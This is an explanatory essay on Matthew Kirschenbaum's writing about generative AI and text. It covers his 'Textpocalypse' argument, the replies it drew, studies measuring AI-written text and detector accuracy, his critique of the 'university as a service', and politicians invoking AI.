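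The chapters on labour are the strongest because their stories support an argument about who did the work and who got the credit. The stories don't have a simple moral, since Handley told Kirschenbaum that she had quite liked all the retyping because it made her feel "a real part of the process". The New Republic's reviewer pointed out that the evidence is skewed, because office typists left records and the wives who typed at home mostly did not.

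### From spell-check to generative AI

In April 2023 the historian Karin Wulf interviewed Kirschenbaum for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. She asked how readers would know whether a person or a machine had written a text. He replied, admitting that he meant to provoke, that within a decade "we won't know and we won't care very much either".

Writers had accepted spell-check, then grammar check, then predictive text in their word processors, so Kirschenbaum expected generative AI to take hold "in exactly the same way". He thought most documents would mix human and machine writing. In the best case, a thinking person would revise the software's output and work it into their own prose. He considered this a softer version of the "textpocalypse", his name for a flood of machine-made text.

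The comparison fits how the tools spread. Companies were already building AI into word processors in 2023, so people could start using it without deciding to, much as they had with spell-check. The comparison also fits the embarrassment about using them. A student who adds a typo to an essay to make it look human is doing what the writers at Iowa did with their pencils. Kirschenbaum expected some authors and publishers to sell their work as "100% human", like organic food, which is close to the disclaimers of the 1980s.

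The comparison works much less well for the writing itself. The MT/ST typed out sentences that Deighton had composed and Handley had typed in. A basic spell-checker looks for words that aren't on its list, but the writer has already chosen what to say. A large language model can supply the sentence, including a false claim that the writer has never considered. Predictive text comes in between, so each step is small, but along the way the software goes from correcting what someone wrote to writing it.

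Early word processors sometimes produced letters that nobody had composed for the recipient. The German insurer Allianz used the MT/ST to assemble condolence letters from stored passages, which a clerk could call up by number. But a person had written each passage, and someone at Allianz could check them all.

The people who help an author write might be a better precedent for AI. In 1962 the economist Milton Friedman thanked his wife for piecing together *Capitalism and Freedom* from scraps of his lectures and turning them into something closer to written English. The writer Wendell Berry said in 1987 that his wife, who typed his work, sometimes understood better than he did what he ought to say. Both men published under their own names, and readers don't seem to have minded. These examples support Kirschenbaum's prediction about hybrids better than spell-check does. However, a wife or an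 editor can explain why she changed a sentence and take some responsibility for it.

He predicts that by 2033 readers will be unable to tell who or what wrote a document, and that they won't care. The first prediction is more likely to come true. Someone who gets a moving letter of condolence from a friend may be hurt to learn that the friend had AI write it. Readers stopped worrying about word processors because the machines hadn't written the books. In 1985 practically every book in the bookshop was written by a human, so readers would have learned very little from a promise that a novel was. Now that promise can be false, and if publishers can charge extra for "100% human" books in 2033, it will be because some readers still care.

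## How did he come to write about generative AI, and what does he argue?

Kirschenbaum was already speaking about AI and literature as a graduate student. In October 1996 he gave a talk, "Poesis Ex Machina", to the Society for Literature and Science in Atlanta. It was a preliminary to the paper on the poetics of artificial intelligence that he read that December. His CV also lists an essay from November 1997, "Machine Visions: Towards a Poetics of Artificial Intelligence", with typographic animations by the designer Michael Worthington. Poetics is the study of how literary works are put together, and his use of the word suggests that he thought critics could study a program's output the same way.

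He returned to machine-made literature in "Spec Acts", which he gave as a lecture in 2019 and published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It discusses *1 the Road*, a 20,000-word novel. In March 2017 Ross Goodwin drove from New York to New Orleans, following Jack Kerouac's route, while sensors on the car fed data to a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The network produced the novel's prose. Kirschenbaum's abstract, reproduced by the University of Maryland, quotes the opening: "It was nine-seventeen in the morning, and the house was heavy." Goodwin did set off at 9.17, but no person chose to describe the house as heavy.

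Philosophers call a promise a speech act, because saying "I promise" is also doing something. Kirschenbaum argues that algorithms instead perform "spec acts", short for speculative acts. He called Goodwin's novel a "boutique" example of the most widely read and written kind of text in the world, by which he meant text that machines produce for other machines. When someone opens a web page, for instance, the browser and the server exchange lines of text that the person never sees. Goodwin's novel lets people read this kind of text. Kirschenbaum was still using the idea in April 2026, when the abstract for his Price Lab talk compared much online reading to eavesdropping on conversations among machines.

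### Meaning without an author

In June 2023 Kirschenbaum edited "Again Theory", an online forum for the journal *Critical Inquiry*. The title plays on "Against Theory", a 1982 essay in which Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued that a text means what its author intended. They imagined waves leaving the lines of a Wordsworth poem in the sand, and argued that if nobody wrote the lines, the marks only look like language. Chatbots' answers raise the same problem, and people now read them routinely.

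The forum also discussed "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and colleagues argued that language models master the form of language without understanding it or intending to communicate. Vadde reports in *Inside and outside the Language Machines* (2024) that Kirschenbaum called the paper "red meat" for a graduate seminar in literary theory. Many theorists had spent their careers denying that meaning depends on a speaker's intention. Vadde says most contributors could accept the paper's warnings about huge, biased models while rejecting its account of meaning.

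Kirschenbaum himself warns that a flood of AI-generated text can overwhelm a website, a risk that doesn't depend on who is right about whether the sentences mean anything.

### "Prepare for the Textpocalypse"

That warning began with a tweet on 12 February 2023 about AI running amok, according to *Thoughts on the Textpocalypse* (Heckman, 2023). The Atlantic published Kirschenbaum's essay on 8 March, and the University of Maryland's *Prepare for the Textpocalypse* page has the full text.

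Kirschenbaum's argument starts with plain text, which software can search, copy and rearrange, and which is the easiest digital format to automate. Text also underlies nearly everything else online, including the code of web pages and the labels attached to photographs. A model that can write prose can also write code. Kirschenbaum therefore expected the "read-write web", where people post as well as read, to give way to a "write-write web" that writes and perhaps rewires itself.

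He then turns to the commercial web, where writing is "content" and much of its purpose is to give advertisers somewhere to place ads. Kirschenbaum borrows the columnist William Safire's point that content can do its job without being true. A recipe with the wrong oven temperature still earns money from the ads around it. Content farms, which publish cheap articles in bulk, had to pay people to write them. Once software could do that work, he saw no incentive for anyone to hold back. The technology site CNET had already published dozens of AI-assisted stories, and more than half were at one point found to contain errors.

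So far, a person has to type the prompt. But the week before the essay came out, OpenAI released a way for other software to use ChatGPT directly, so one program could prompt another and post the results without anyone reading them. Something similar happened on a small scale in June 2022, when someone connected an open-source model to the message board 4chan and it posted 15,000 mostly toxic messages in 24 hours.

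In the last step, AI companies collect text from the web to train new models, and they will inevitably collect some that earlier models wrote. The new models then produce more machine text, so even more of it goes into the models that follow.

Kirschenbaum's essay is more tentative than its title. He wrote that we "may" quickly reach a point where machine-written language is the norm, and that there "may prove to be" no reliable way to filter it. He left open whether a fully automated textpocalypse would ever happen. He was much more certain that AI was already taking hold in everyday writing done to a deadline. A science-fiction magazine had just closed to submissions because of a flood of automated stories, and a major research university had admitted using ChatGPT for a campus email about the mass shooting at Michigan State.

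Near the end of the essay, he reports that his word processor had logged 941 minutes of editing and about 60 revisions on it. He wasn't worried that ChatGPT could have written it better, but he was worried that it might not matter whether it could. This is the strongest part of the argument, because it doesn't rely on AI writing badly. *AI University in Ruins* (2024) complains that critics often judge AI by outdated models such as ChatGPT 3.5. The CNET example is now dated in the same way, but the economic argument isn't, since a publisher has even less reason to pay a writer when the free version is good.

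A month later he told The Scholarly Kitchen that websites would start rewriting themselves for individual visitors, using data companies already collect about them. He had once asked scholars to record which edition of *Afternoon* they had read, but a page that is different for every reader has no edition to record.

### Three replies

Davin Heckman, a scholar of digital culture, thought Kirschenbaum hadn't gone far enough. He predicted a boom in words followed by a crash. Once people realised that an online space was full of convincing but empty text, they would stop trusting it, and the honest writing there would lose its value too. He also feared that people who asked chatbots for answers would lose the habit of learning from one another. Asking a neighbour how to prune a tree, for example, is also a way of getting to know the neighbour.

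Heckman offers little evidence for these predictions, and he defends that choice. He argues that media scholars in the United States are expected to be cautious about harms while technology companies may speculate wildly about benefits, so critics should be free to ask what could go wrong before it does. That is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't make the predictions more likely to come true. He has since become more hopeful. In *AI: A Matter of Significance*, Heckman (2026) writes that people living inside large communication systems still joke, lie, omit things and invent stories, and so keep part of themselves out of those systems' reach.

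In *Textpocalypse Now?*, Søren Bro Pold (2023) replied to Heckman that much of this had already happened. Academics under pressure to publish were producing far more than anyone could read, and universities were judging them by citation counts without reading the papers. He also doubted that language had ever been a home free of technology. He did worry about reading, because people decide whether to trust a text partly from its references and from the sense that someone meant what it says, and AI can imitate both. This is a useful correction to the essay, in which Kirschenbaum says a lot about how machine text gets made and little about how anyone should read it.

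Bajohr (2024), in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, asked what readers assume about a text when they know nothing about its origin. His early test was a computer-generated Christmas poem that the German computer scientist Theo Lutz published in a youth magazine in December 1960, under the name "electronus" and without explanation. One reader complained about modern poets. Another didn't understand the poem but felt that "there is something behind it". Only one recognised it as the work of a computer. The rest assumed that a person had written it and had wanted to say something.

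Bajohr expects that assumption to give way to doubt as machine text spreads. But he thinks people can't keep wondering whether a person or a machine wrote each text they read, so they may eventually stop asking and look only at what the text says. He calls texts read this way "post-artificial". He expects this change to come later for literature, because its readers care more about authors.

He is probably right about instruction manuals and weather reports, but he is less convincing about writing that depends on someone having been there. A restaurant review is worth reading only if somebody ate the meal, and readers can't check that from the text. They may well get tired of asking who wrote it, but then they would have good reason to stop reading reviews.

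### How much of it has happened?

AI-generated text has spread quickly, but by 2025 it was not yet the norm in the kinds of writing that researchers had measured most carefully. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 about 18 per cent of the text in consumer complaints about financial companies, and up to 24 per cent in corporate press releases, was written with AI assistance. Jenna Russell and colleagues checked 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025 and classed about 9 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated.

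These figures may not hold for the whole web, because newspapers have editors and reputations to lose, unlike the content farms Kirschenbaum had in mind. The researchers also counted text that people had written with some help from AI, which is closer to his softer version of the textpocalypse than to machines prompting machines.

His other claim, about filtering, was too pessimistic for longer texts. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, tested several detectors in 2025. The best one, a commercial program called Pangram, made almost no mistakes on medium-length and long passages. Russell's team used the same program for the newspaper study, which two of Pangram's founders co-wrote. Detectors that worked in 2025 may not work on the models of late 2026, and a short social media post gives them much less text to analyze. Even when detection is accurate, someone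 must still decide whether to block a report that a person drafted and AI half rewrote.

The two claims are hard to reconcile. Researchers who say that a particular newspaper article is machine-made must be able to recognise machine text, so if their counts are right, filtering is at least partly possible. Liang's team avoided the problem by estimating the share of AI writing from word patterns across thousands of documents, without classifying any single one. If detectors do stop working, researchers may still be able to estimate how much text is machine-made, but not to tell which texts are.

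In 2025 Kirschenbaum gave the University of Maryland an example he called "an alarm bell". A project that tracked word use in some forty languages had shut down, he said, because its researchers could no longer assume that their samples were mostly human. The project he describes matches wordfreq, which Robyn Speer stopped updating in September 2024. Speer did blame generative AI for polluting the data, as Kirschenbaum says, but also gave two reasons he leaves out. Twitter and Reddit had cut off data that used to be free, and Speer no longer wanted to be part of a field that generative AI had taken over. The closure shows that an expert had lost confidence in the web as a record of human language, not that machines write most of it.

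### The university as a service

Many companies now subscribe to software instead of buying it outright, and the supplier keeps control of the program. This is called software as a service. Kirschenbaum and Rita Raley, an English professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, think universities are going the same way. Their paper *AI and the University as a Service* (2024) describes an institution that still provides the lecturers, content and degrees but rents its technology, delivery of teaching and support services from outside companies.

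They imagine a company offering to record lectures for disabled students at a university that can't afford to do it. In return, the company will keep the recordings, train its own language models on them, and later sell the university access to those models, which the university's own staff will have helped to make. To show that this is plausible, they point to West Virginia University, where an administrator had raised the idea of replacing language teachers with an app.

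Kirschenbaum and Raley think this began before AI. Universities were already renting software for courses and video calls, and decisions were moving from academics to technology offices. They end by saying that AI "is not the prompt, it is the punctuation", meaning that it completes something already under way. AAUP's *What Does AI Do*, a 2026 magazine essay, supports them with a case from 2012, when opponents tried to remove the president of the University of Virginia, partly because she wasn't enthusiastic enough about massive open online courses. She kept her job.

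AI does add something new, though, because a university can read the terms of a software contract but can't easily find out what went into a language model. Kirschenbaum and Raley worry that models trained on sites such as 4chan, Reddit and X will absorb the politics of those sites, and that universities will then brand these models with their own mascots and use them for everything from marketing to health services. The University of Michigan and Arizona State had already announced their own AI services.

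Kirschenbaum and Raley (2024) continued the argument in *AI May Ruin the University as We Know It*, published in the Chronicle of Higher Education, a newspaper for academics. The article starts with a post promoting Google's NotebookLM. The post's advice to students was to record their lectures, upload them with their notes and let the software summarise everything. At the end of the week they could have it summarise the summaries as a podcast with two synthetic hosts.

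Aarthi Vadde, an English professor at Duke, published a response alongside the 2024 article. She found its diagnosis "airtight" but was more hopeful about what teachers could do. She thinks people who teach writing and literature can still shape whether and how students use AI, and should take a leading part in those decisions. She suggests having students discuss Leibniz's 1685 remark about his calculating machine, that excellent men shouldn't waste hours on calculation when a machine could do it, and whether they think the same is true of writing.

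It is a good lesson plan, but it works only where teachers still control their own lessons. Kirschenbaum and Raley had pointed out that many instructors don't set their own syllabuses, and that staff on faculty committees were losing their say over contracts. Vadde doesn't explain how they would get it back.

### Task forces and detection software

In January 2023 the Modern Language Association and the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an organisation for writing teachers, set up a joint task force on AI, and Kirschenbaum served on it until 2025. It produced working papers, webinars and teaching materials. He and Raley called this work vital, but noted that the papers were not official policy, so the two organisations could respond quickly without committing themselves to anything. He now sits on a second Modern Language Association task force, on AI in research and teaching.

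He also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which defends academic freedom and professors' role in running universities. Drawing on a survey of about 500 AAUP members, the report recommends that academics share in decisions about which AI systems a university buys and how it uses them, and that people be able to opt out. This is a practical answer to "university as a service" because it addresses who makes the purchasing decisions. However, opting out will be difficult when the AI is built into the software that runs the course.

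Kirschenbaum won't use AI detection software in his classes. He told the University of Maryland that he doesn't want to be "a cop in the classroom", and that the software isn't nearly reliable enough, especially when students write in non-standard English. A 2023 study by Liang and colleagues supports the second point. They ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged more than half as AI-generated.

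Detectors have improved since then, which weakens the argument from reliability but doesn't remove it. A program that wrongly flags one essay in a thousand would still accuse dozens of innocent students a year at a university that marks tens of thousands of essays, and a student can't easily prove that she wrote her own sentences. Newspapers can accept that error rate in a survey, but a disciplinary panel shouldn't. His first objection would still apply if detectors were perfect, because it is about the kind of teacher he wants to be.

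### AI in government, and the books to come

Since 2025 Kirschenbaum has also written about how politicians talk about AI. In February of that year, constituents at a town hall in Georgia asked Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman, how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would keep providing essential services after large job cuts. As Kirschenbaum tells it, McCormick replied that AI could now do the work. He didn't name a system or cite any test comparing one with the agency's scientists. Kirschenbaum calls AI in such moments "a kind of magic passphrase" that lets a politician avoid the question.

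He then argues that officials are using AI as cover for an extreme agenda, which gives a few people access to sensitive data and leaves everyone else with fewer government services. The McCormick story strongly supports the point about the passphrase. It is weaker evidence of a deliberate cover, since McCormick may have believed what he said. To show intent, Kirschenbaum would need documents or testimony from the people who planned the cuts.

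Despite these concerns, he said in the same interview, "I am not an AI-naysayer," adding that there would be "no Great Unplugging" and that he still had moments of wonder. He had told The Scholarly Kitchen in 2023 that it might be "an existential mistake" for the humanities only to resist AI. His department at Maryland was then starting a minor in digital storytelling so that students could use these tools creatively.

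He is writing a book on each subject. In May 2025 he hoped to publish the one on government, a short book he called "US of AI", within a year. The Price Lab notice for his April 2026 talk still listed a book on "the weaponization of AI", apparently the same project, as work in progress. The other book, *Textpocalypse*, is about the political economy of text, meaning who profits from writing and who does the work. In 2024 he described it as a short book, and Tech Policy Press now lists it for 2027.
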